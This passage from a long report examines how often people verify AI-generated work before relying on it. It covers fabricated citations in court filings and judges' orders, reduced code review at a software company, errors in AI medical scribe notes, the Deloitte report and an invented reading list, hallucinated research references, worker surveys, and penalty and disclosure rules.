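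Legal Reader reports that penalties for similar errors also range from a warning to suspension, and argues that some people may take the risk if the worst they expect is mild. Oregon's Court of Appeals has made its penalties easier to predict. It set fees per infraction in December 2025 and used them to fine one lawyer $2,000, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026).

### Errors in judges' own orders

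In a Northwestern University study cited by ComplexDiscovery, more than 60% of federal judges reported using AI tools in their judicial work. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, so it doesn't allow fines against judges whose orders cite invented cases.

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by a federal judge in Mississippi that blocked a state law on teaching about diversity in public schools. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misidentified parties, quoted text that wasn't in the legislation and referred to statements by people who did not exist. The district court said a law clerk had used AI, and called the errors "clerical".

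In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside the later injunction in the case and ordered that a different judge take over. Separately, an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that one of his orders cited two invented cases.

Judges answer for their mistakes mainly through appeals, public embarrassment and misconduct inquiries. The losing side has a strong reason to check every citation in an order. But the order may already have taken effect by the time the losing side finds an error, and the people bound by it then have to pay for an appeal or ask the same judge to reconsider.

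## Unchecked errors in medicine, software, consulting, news and research

Few other professionals face the scrutiny that lawyers get from opponents and judges. Nobody is paid to discredit a doctor's notes, and only the client reads many consulting reports. The table compares six fields by who is responsible for the work, who else looks at it, how soon errors become apparent and who suffers the consequences.

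| Field | Who answers for it | Who else looks | How soon an error shows | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The lawyer who signs | Opponent, judge | Often days or weeks | Client, opponent, court |
| Software | The developer and team | Colleagues, AI reviewers, tests | Seconds for a crash, much longer for a hidden flaw | The company and its users |
| Medicine | The clinician who signs | Later clinicians | At a later visit, or never | The patient |
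| Consulting | The firm | The client, and the public if the report comes out | Weeks or months, or never | The client and people its decisions affect |
| News | Writer and publisher | Editors, readers | Often days | Readers, the publisher |
| Research | The authors | Peer reviewers, later readers | Months or years, or never | Later researchers |

These arrangements are typical but vary within each field. The third and fourth columns matter for incentives because they list factors that affect whether a person ever faces consequences for missing an error.

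### Software

Many programming errors become obvious as soon as someone runs the code. Programmers also write tests, which run part of a program and compare the result with the correct one. Once a test exists, it can run automatically on every change, so checking for that error takes almost no effort. But tests only find errors that someone thought to test for. Code with a security flaw may pass them all, so companies also use code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into the main code.

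*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a software company that pushed hard for more output. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

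The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person checked fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool checked rose from about 19% to 84%. As a result, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human check.

Human checks also became lighter. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have done as much careful checking as before and approved most of the extra code without it.

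This did not visibly worsen the usual signs of trouble. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

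Less reassuringly, they also found that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Either way, the results don't show that human code review was unnecessary. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or some errors may not have come to light yet.

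The company's target gave reviewers little reason to slow down, because holding up a change to look for errors lowered the number the company was counting. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiments who had to answer for speed were in a similar position. But the target, the new tools and the extra volume all arrived within months of each other, so the study can't show how much of the decline in checking came from the target. AI-written changes were as likely to get a human check as other changes by the same developer in the same month. People were checking less of everything, which suggests a shortage of reviewers' time more than special trust in AI.

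Public code shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for a group with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

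### Medicine

Nothing stops running when a medical note contains an error. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to check and sign. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 resulting drafts. They found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the drafts. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

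No doctor had checked these drafts, so the figure measures the errors doctors have to catch rather than the ones they miss. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which would have prevented two kinds of error, including invented patient names. When Fox and colleagues left out those two kinds, the rate was 24.8%.

The people who choose AI scribes may also have weak incentives to catch errors. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how a provincial purchasing agency approved 20 scribe systems. In the agency's own tests, nine of the 20 made up information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a bidder's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A bidder could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Doctors had guidelines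 on checking the notes but did not have to confirm that they had checked them.

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors rated AI-drafted clinical notes from their own clinics. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18% of the 356 rated drafts left out something the doctor thought important enough to include, and 11.5% contained a hallucination. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

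In a larger set of 960 notes from the same pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Those unedited notes shouldn't all be counted as unchecked, because doctors reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they rated, though they could report only the errors they noticed. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Writing style probably explains some of that difference, but their drafts are unlikely to have differed so much in quality.

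Few studies count the errors that remain after a clinician has checked a draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from that draft, five removed the false statement and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions. When the same doctors wrote those notes without an AI draft, they left out the same details 58% of the time, so the omissions may not have mattered much.

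*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors who were short of time. Ten junior doctors read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve a summary of the hospital stay. Some summaries came from an AI and others from the patient's own doctors, and the junior doctors did not know which. Senior doctors then made 200 comparisons of the edited versions, also without knowing who had written the originals.

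They judged the version that began with a doctor's draft to contain less false content in 52 comparisons and the AI-drafted version to contain less in 19, and they saw no difference in 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI-drafted summaries were more complete. Three minutes is very little time to compare a summary with the record of a hospital stay, and these stays averaged nearly six days. The models were also old (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and the software has since been updated to link each statement to the note it came from. Those links make checking easier, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiment.

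Older speech-to-text software gives a rough idea of how many errors people remove. According to the review *For the record*, human checking cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, leaving about an eighth of the original rate. Doctors had dictated those notes, so the errors were probably easier to recognise than a plausible sentence that nobody said.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability said they put more effort into correcting AI drafts. This fits the idea that people check more when they expect to answer for their work. But these clinicians also had to document more complex reasoning, which an AI may get wrong more often, and the study relied on their own reports of effort.

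The patient bears most of the harm from a missed error, and the doctor who signed the AI-drafted note may never hear about it. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how a wrong dose can pass from a note into the next medication list, a referral or another AI's summary. A later doctor can question a wrong dose, but if the note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, that doctor has no sign in the note that the patient mentioned it. Sorin and Klang call for studies that follow errors after the doctor signs.

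AI also drafts replies to patients' messages, and clinicians often avoid passing on unchecked errors by ignoring the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts. In the Dutch-language study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but more than half of those replies kept at most a tenth of the suggested text.

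Ignoring a draft can be sensible. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, that correcting an AI reply may take longer than writing one. If so, the draft saves time only for a doctor who is willing to send it with little checking. These studies show how often clinicians use AI drafts, but none counts the errors that reached patients, so we can't tell from them how well clinicians check the drafts.

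### Consulting

A consulting firm answers to the client who pays for its report, and the client often lacks the time or expertise to check it. In December 2024, an Australian government department commissioned Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The report, which the department published on 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

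Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, exposed the errors. He worked for neither Deloitte nor the department and had no contract at stake. He found more than a dozen fabrications attributed to his colleagues, Accounting Times reports, and could recognise them without looking anything up. To a reader from outside the field, they would have looked like ordinary academic references.

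Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 fee, according to the Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and said the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. If that is right, the client could have acted on the report for years without discovering that the references were false, because its decisions would not have depended on them.

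Checking the references would have cost little compared with the fee. Suppose the report had 150 references, each took five minutes to open and read, and the time cost A$400 an hour. The check would have taken 12.5 hours and cost A$5,000, a little over 1% of the contract. A firm that expected even a small chance of a refund and bad publicity should have paid for it. Deloitte's staff may have underestimated the chance of an error or assumed that a colleague had checked, as lawyers did in the *Lexos* and Illinois cases.

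A second case followed within weeks, when Fortune (2025) reported in November that a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada contained fabricated research. Both reports were for governments, but a private client that finds an invented reference can ask for a correction without telling anyone. Two public cases are therefore almost no evidence of how common such errors are.

### News

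A newspaper's name on an article suggests that an editor has checked it. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer supplement with a list of recommended books. AI had made up more than half of the books and attributed them to real authors, including Isabel Allende.

The writer used AI to prepare the list and didn't check the result. He produced it for King Features, which sells content to newspapers and is owned by the publisher Hearst. King Features supplied the supplement, and the newspapers distributed it. An executive at the company that owns the *Sun-Times* told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section, and that the company had never reviewed supplements it bought from King Features (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The programmer Willison's blog quotes the executive as saying this was mainly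 because the material came from a newspaper publisher.

In NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, the writer likewise said that the paper trusted the content it bought to be accurate. He said the fault was entirely his. The list had no byline, so readers could not see who had written it. They also couldn't easily see who had supplied it because, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), the cover carried the newspaper's name without the usual label for bought content.

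Each buyer therefore had reason to think that someone earlier had checked, but the only person who knew about the AI had not checked. The newspapers had no reason to expect invented books, so a larger penalty for publishing them might not have made the papers check.

The error was easy to find, and the writer told reporters he couldn't believe he had missed something so obvious. Readers noticed it within days, after one posted a photograph of the page. King Features then fired the writer, according to Fortune (2025). That was a severe penalty, but he may have thought it very unlikely when he submitted the list. Readers suffered little harm, mostly a wasted trip to a library or bookshop. The newspapers, which had bought the content to save effort, lost credibility.

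### Research

Invented references are easiest to count in published research, because anyone with a bibliographic index can check them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large counts. One, published in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, covers about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose tenfold in about three years, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

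The other count, by Zhao and colleagues, was much higher, at an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across four collections of papers. The collections hold about 111 million references, so even if all of them dated from 2025, the rate would be about one in 755. The *Lancet* figures work out to roughly one in 16,000 for that year, assuming that papers had the same average number of references throughout. The two studies covered different literature and counted in different ways, but both found a rise, so the trend is much more certain than the true rate.

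Experts in language models make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched every paper from three leading natural language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found at least one invented reference in nearly 300 of them. About half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025. More than 100 of the EMNLP papers were in the main programme or the companion volume for other accepted papers, and the rest were in workshops. Many of the researchers who wrote these papers study language models for a living, so ignorance of hallucination is unlikely to explain the errors.

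*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found smaller numbers in research on teaching computing. It checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were hallucinated. At the one conference with full figures for both years, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Seven of the 30 came from one paper, so one careless team can noticeably change a count this small.

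Authors have had little to lose from a false reference. Publication helps their careers, and the EMNLP papers were accepted despite citing invented sources. When a paper has several authors, each can assume that another has checked the references. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid and anonymous. The papers in the *Lancet* study averaged about 50 references, so searching for every title would take a reviewer most of an hour. The reviewer would gain nothing from it, and nobody would blame them for skipping it.

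Most of the harm falls on later readers. A researcher may waste an afternoon looking for a paper that doesn't exist, or copy the reference into a new article without checking it. A false reference in a medical paper could make a treatment seem supported by evidence when it isn't, as in the pharmacist's draft. The counts in the four studies cover only sources that don't exist, not real papers that an AI has misdescribed.

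### Why some fields look worse than others

The number of known errors depends on how many documents people produce with AI, how many of those contain an uncaught error, and how many of those errors someone later finds and makes public. Suppose two professions each produce 100,000 such documents a year, and 1% of them contain a serious error. If opponents find and publicise 20% of the errors in one profession, while outsiders happen to find and publicise 0.5% in the other, the first will have 200 known cases and the second will have five. The first will look forty times worse, although members of both professions are equally careful.

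Law is like the first profession in this example, and consulting is like the second. Medical notes are also private, and even a patient who reads one may not know that a detail is wrong.

Audits avoid some of this problem because researchers choose which documents to examine, but their results depend heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues had the same AI model judge possible errors in medical notes, it confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. They also cite a study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes written by doctors. A count of errors in AI drafts can therefore include errors that would have occurred without AI.

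The records do support some differences between fields. Errors that crash a program or fail a test are found sooner, and at less cost, than errors in a medical note. In court, someone has a direct reason to look for mistakes, whereas the errors in the Deloitte report and the reading list became public because outsiders happened to notice them. Doctors and consultants can also pass more of the harm from errors on to other people than a software company can when its own product stops working.

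Invented sources got past lawyers, consultants, journalists and researchers, although a quick search would have shown that most of the sources didn't exist. These people had very different amounts to lose. Some had signed a certificate and could lose a licence, while others hadn't put their name on the work. Formal responsibility therefore doesn't guarantee even a quick check, though it may still make one more likely.

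But the records can't be used to rank professions by how carefully they check. For example, they don't show that lawyers are more careless than doctors, or that developers catch more errors because they care more about quality. They also don't show whether professions with more at stake check more, because the fields differ in deadlines, AI tools and the effort a check takes. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted documents in each field and an equally thorough search for the same kind of error. Researchers who study published references can search millions of papers without waiting for a complaint, but even they don't know how many of those papers AI helped to write.

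## What workers say about checking

Court records and audits show that errors got through, but they seldom show why nobody caught them. People can give their reasons in surveys, though their answers are less reliable than a count of errors because they may misremember how carefully they worked or want to look careful.

### Reasons for checking and for skipping it

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants were recruited online and paid £10 each, and about 72% were under 35. They described real tasks they had used AI for and said whether they had thought critically during each one. One nurse, for example, had used ChatGPT to write a leaflet for diabetic patients. Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 tasks (59%).

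That figure covers more than checking, because critical thinking here included setting a goal and rewording the prompt. In their written answers, 125 people described checking the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources or their own knowledge. Only 23 described looking up the sources that the AI had cited, though many of the tasks, such as making an image, would have had no citations.

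Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, the odds that they reported critical thinking halved, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, and by about 36% with each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. General trust in generative AI made no measurable difference once Lee and colleagues had accounted for these ratings, which suggests that people judge the AI task by task.

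The rule p × q × L > c predicts this. People who are confident in the AI think an error is unlikely (a low p), and people who are confident in their own judgement expect to find an error if there is one (a high q). But the survey did not measure whether the output was right. If people were most confident in the AI on tasks it does well, some of the checks they skipped weren't worth making.

When people explained why they had thought critically, 116 mentioned avoiding bad consequences, 74 mentioned improving their work and 13 mentioned learning. One pharmacist, who had used ChatGPT to help write her professional development records, double-checked them because she had to submit them for review and feared suspension if they were wrong.

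The table shows the main reasons people gave for not thinking critically, or for finding it difficult, and the part of the rule each affects.

| Reason | People who gave it | Part of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted or relied on the AI for the task | 83 | Low p |
| Could not judge the output, often for lack of knowledge | 58 | Low q |
| The task was trivial | 55 | Low L |
| Lack of time | 44 | High c |
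| The output was secondary to their goal | 14 | Low L |
| Checking was not part of their job | 11 | Low L |

Almost twice as many people mentioned trust as mentioned time. These counts come from open-ended answers, so someone who didn't mention time may still have been short of it. A further 72 people had trouble getting the AI to improve a poor answer. One programmer said the AI kept recommending the same wrong solution. These people may have found the error but been unable to correct it.

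High stakes can also discourage checking when they depend on speed. A sales representative told Lee and colleagues that missing a daily quota could mean losing the job, so the representative used AI to save time and had little chance to think about the result. A marketing writer skipped checking because another part of the team did it. That division of work is sensible if the team does check, but the lawyers in the Illinois case made a similar assumption about their colleagues.

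People in the survey generally felt that AI made thinking easier. Even for evaluating and checking quality, they reported less effort than without AI in 55% of the tasks that involved checking. But they reported more effort in 16% of those tasks, compared with about 5% or less for each of the other five kinds of thinking, such as recalling facts or combining ideas.

### How many people rely on unchecked output

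*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger survey, of 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran it with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The samples in most countries matched the adult population by age, gender and region, and 32,352 of the respondents had jobs.

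In the survey, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output at work "without evaluating the information". This headline figure includes 24% who said they did so rarely and 42% who said sometimes, often or very often.

The 66% figure also depends on how much people use AI. Someone who uses it 200 times a year and checks 95% of the output will leave ten outputs unchecked and, if they answer honestly, will be counted in the 66%. In a second set of questions, about half of people, on average, said they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always, for example by verifying its accuracy before using it.

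Answers varied widely by country. In two 2025 reports from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 51% of workers in New Zealand (*Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot*) and 78% in China (*Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot*) said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Workers in the two countries may differ in how often they check, what they use AI for, or how readily they admit to skipping a check.

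Gillespie and colleagues asked workers in 18 industries the same questions and, after accounting for how often people used AI, found no differences between industries in what they call complacent or inappropriate use. An error in a hospital usually matters more than one in a hotel, so this is some evidence against the idea that people in high-stakes fields are more careful. The evidence is weak because the measure combines unchecked reliance with other behaviour, such as uploading confidential files, and because the health sector includes receptionists as well as surgeons.

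Strain at work correlated moderately (0.31) with complacent use. This fits the answers about lack of time in the smaller survey, although a time limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment barely changed how often people overrode wrong chatbot answers. Strained employees may also have jobs in which they use AI more.

Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), but also more likely to say they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% compared with 40%). The difference in reported complacent or inappropriate use remained after Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI. They suggest that trained employees may trust AI too much or feel entitled to decide for themselves how to use it. Training may also teach people what counts as misuse, which would make them more likely to report it.

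Fifty-seven percent of employees said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own. A manager who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a report has less reason to check its sources. Similarly, the lawyers in *Lexos* signed a brief without knowing where its citations came from.

### Developers who distrust the code they use

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey of software developers. In 2025, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell to 29%, from 40% in previous years, according to its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Trust was higher among people who used AI more, at 49% for daily users and 30% for weekly users in the same survey, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust AI may choose to use it more.

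The 2026 survey ran from June to August and drew about 30,900 responses. *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that nearly half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. Almost 79% said it was important or very important for AI to give its sources when they evaluated its code or technical answers. Sources reduce the effort of checking, so these respondents were asking for a lower c.

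Stack Overflow's chief executive described developers' scepticism as a critical safeguard, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. Scepticism only prevents errors if it leads people to check, and a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, suggests that it often doesn't. In that survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it to the project's saved history. Since only 4% fully trusted the code, at least 48% of all the developers neither fully trusted it nor always checked it.

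A developer can skip some checks without being careless. Someone who thinks one change in a thousand is wrong doesn't fully trust the code, but may reasonably skip the check on a prototype. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 88% of the developers used AI for prototypes and 58% for mission-critical services. A developer who gave an answer short of "always" could be checking every line of a payment system and nothing else. The effort may also discourage checking, since 38% said AI code took more effort to review than code from colleagues.

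JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for a report released in November 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 58% said they needed more time to review AI-generated code and other output, and 42% needed more time to correct or rewrite it. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought the AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. If confidence affects checking as Lee and colleagues' results suggest, newer developers may check less.

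None of these samples is random. Our World in Data (2026) notes that anyone can take the Stack Overflow survey and that the site promotes it mainly through its own channels. Highly engaged users were more likely to see the 2025 survey and respond (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). Sonar also invited its own user community (Sonar, *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*). People who follow a company that sells code-checking tools probably care more about checking than most developers do, so 48% could be too high for developers in general.

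### Why polls disagree

Several companies have commissioned polls of other workers, with very different results. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* covers a poll of 2,000 UK workers for O'Reilly, a training company. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* covers a poll of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* covers a poll by the software company Workday. The table compares these polls with the Sonar survey.

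| Survey | Who answered | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | UK workers | Verify an AI answer before proceeding | 24% |
| GWI | UK business leaders | Verify AI output "most of the time" | 29% |
| Sonar | Developers | Always check AI code before committing it | 48% |
| Workday | Employees who use AI every day | Review AI work at least as carefully as human work | 77% |

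These figures don't show that developers check twice as often as other workers, because the survey questions have different standards for checking, and the Workday question has hardly any. Someone who skims AI drafts as quickly as colleagues' reports belongs in the 77%, but might not claim to verify anything. Even "always check" could mean running a full set of tests or glancing at the screen.

In the GWI poll, another 31% of leaders checked only occasionally, and 36% checked the output with a different AI tool. A second tool may catch some errors, but it may also make the same mistake, and a wrong answer has no consequences for either tool.

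GWI also asked who is responsible when a decision based on AI goes wrong. Only 20% of leaders named the employee who used the output, while 34% said responsibility was shared, 23% named the organisation and 22% named the AI provider. If employees expect their managers to think this way, they have less personal reason to check. But the question was general, and a manager may be less forgiving after a real loss.

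Some people notice a possible problem in AI output and use it anyway. *Half of Employees Say They Rely Too Much on AI* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 2,500 employees and IT leaders for GoTo, a communications software company. In the survey, 43% of employees said they had used AI-generated content despite suspecting that it was of low quality or contained errors. Because the question covered both, some of them may have suspected only dull writing rather than a mistake.

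The polls provide more evidence about how much time checking takes than about whether employers allow time for it. Workday found that rework, which includes checking output and correcting errors, used up almost 40% of the time AI saved. At that rate, an employee who saves ten hours would spend about four of them on rework. If the employer has filled all ten hours with new tasks, the employee has to work longer or check less. In the O'Reilly poll, 35% of workers said they had received no guidance or training on AI.

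The companies behind these polls usually have something to sell. O'Reilly concludes that workers need training, and Sonar uses its survey to report that its customers are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. This gives the companies a reason to choose questions that reveal a problem and to publicise the most alarming result, though the answers may still be accurate.

### Reported and observed checking

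People probably overstate how much they check. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that it may understate careless use because respondents want to give acceptable answers. People can also overstate their checking by mistake, because they forget some of the drafts they accepted without much thought.

Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, provide some evidence on how far what people say about checking matches what they do. In six studies with 1,341 people, they developed a 13-item questionnaire on how people use AI, including how readily they check its sources and content. In the last study, participants also judged whether information from a chatbot was true. Those with higher scores used more checking methods, used them more often and judged more accurately.

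Self-reports help show who checks more than others, which supports using them to study people's reasons for checking or not checking, as Lee and colleagues did. They are less reliable for measuring how much anyone checks. Suppose one person claims to check 90% of AI output but checks 50%, while another claims 60% but checks 20%. Their answers rank them correctly but overstate both rates by 40 percentage points.

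To measure the gap between how often people say they check and how often they do, researchers would need to compare people's answers with a log of what they opened, tested or changed. Even a log may not show how much someone checked. A reviewer who approves a code change without comment, as many did at the company that He and colleagues studied, may have read every line or none.

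## Changes to penalties, liability and rewards

Many workers who skipped checks said they trusted the AI or thought the task was trivial. Courts, publishers and software projects can't easily change how much people trust a chatbot, but they can change the consequences for people who pass on unchecked errors. Some have imposed stricter duties or penalties, and the curl software project stopped paying a reward.

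### Guidance for lawyers

In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and managers must set clear policies for their staff. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent checking an AI draft, but not for the hours the AI saved. The opinion is advisory and carries no penalty of its own.

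English lawyers had received similar warnings from their professional bodies since 2023. In June 2025 the High Court considered two cases in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) in which lawyers had apparently ignored these warnings. In one, a junior barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. In the other, a solicitor in an £89.4 million dispute relied on legal research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court in that dispute, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, and one fake decision was attributed to the judge handling the application.

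The High Court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research, or relies on someone who has, must check the results against an authoritative source. It warned that public criticism alone would rarely be enough, and concluded that more guidance would not solve the problem by itself.

In England, deliberately misleading a court can lead to two years in prison for contempt, or up to life for perverting the course of justice. A person commits contempt only if they know the material is false or have no honest belief that it is true. The solicitor had believed his client's citations, so he had not committed contempt. The barrister denied using AI. The court found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against her but decided not to, partly because she was very junior and might have had poor supervision. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

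The threat of prison does little to make an honest but careless lawyer check, because someone who never looked can truthfully deny knowing that a case was fake. The realistic penalties for that lawyer are an order to pay costs, public criticism and a regulator's investigation.

### Certificates and disclosure

Some US judges require more than the usual signature on AI-assisted filings. According to Yeary (2026), Judge Broderick in New York requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing, including people without a lawyer, to disclose it and sign a certificate. In a case listed by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a court said it would strike out AI-assisted filings that came without a signed certificate of accuracy.

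Signing a certificate shortly before filing reminds lawyers to check their work. It can also raise the penalty for an error, because a lawyer who cites a fake case after signing without checking has also made a false statement to the court. Disclosing AI use lets the judge and the opponent know which filings to examine closely. That makes errors more likely to be found, but it also gives careless users a reason to hide their use of AI.

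Suppose an unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a fake case, and a lawyer loses $10,000 if someone finds it. If disclosing AI use raises the chance of discovery from 40% to 80%, the lawyer's expected loss rises from $800 to $1,600. A penalty for concealing AI use would apply only if someone found the fake case, which happens 8% of the time without disclosure. To make disclosure worthwhile, the penalty would have to exceed $10,000, on top of the original loss. A lawyer who has checked every case loses nothing by disclosing, as long as the judge and client don't object to AI itself.

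No study appears to have measured whether these orders lead lawyers to check more. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that inconsistent court rules have done little to prevent fake citations, and calls for a national rule with a stronger deterrent. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (Martinson, 2025) also describes continuing problems. But, as with sanctions, continuing problems don't show that the orders failed. A better test would compare judges in the same district with and without such orders, since courts often assign cases within a district at random.

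The orders also have drawbacks. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* points out that some are vague about which tools they cover, while others extend to software that doesn't produce finished text or invent material. They may also discourage people from using AI that would make legal help cheaper. One Illinois judge withdrew his order after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

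Newer proposals focus on responsibility for the document. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report for England and Wales, proposes exempting uses such as spell checking and transcription from any declaration. Lawyers would not have to disclose AI use in legal arguments if a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. But they would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Judges can look up cited cases, but they have no similar way to check whether AI changed a witness's memory of events.

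*Commit or Abstain?* reports that California's State Bar has proposed an explicit duty to check that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Under a Texas proposal, signing a filing would mean vouching that its citations, quotations and accounts of court rulings are not fabricated. Rules like these apply whatever tool the lawyer used, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI, and lawyers who trust specialist legal software are also covered. In October 2026 a federal court examined filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

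### A year's ban for researchers

In May 2026, arXiv, the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. After the ban, authors must have a paper accepted by a peer-reviewed outlet before they can post it on arXiv, according to 404 Media. The Next Web called the ban the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform.

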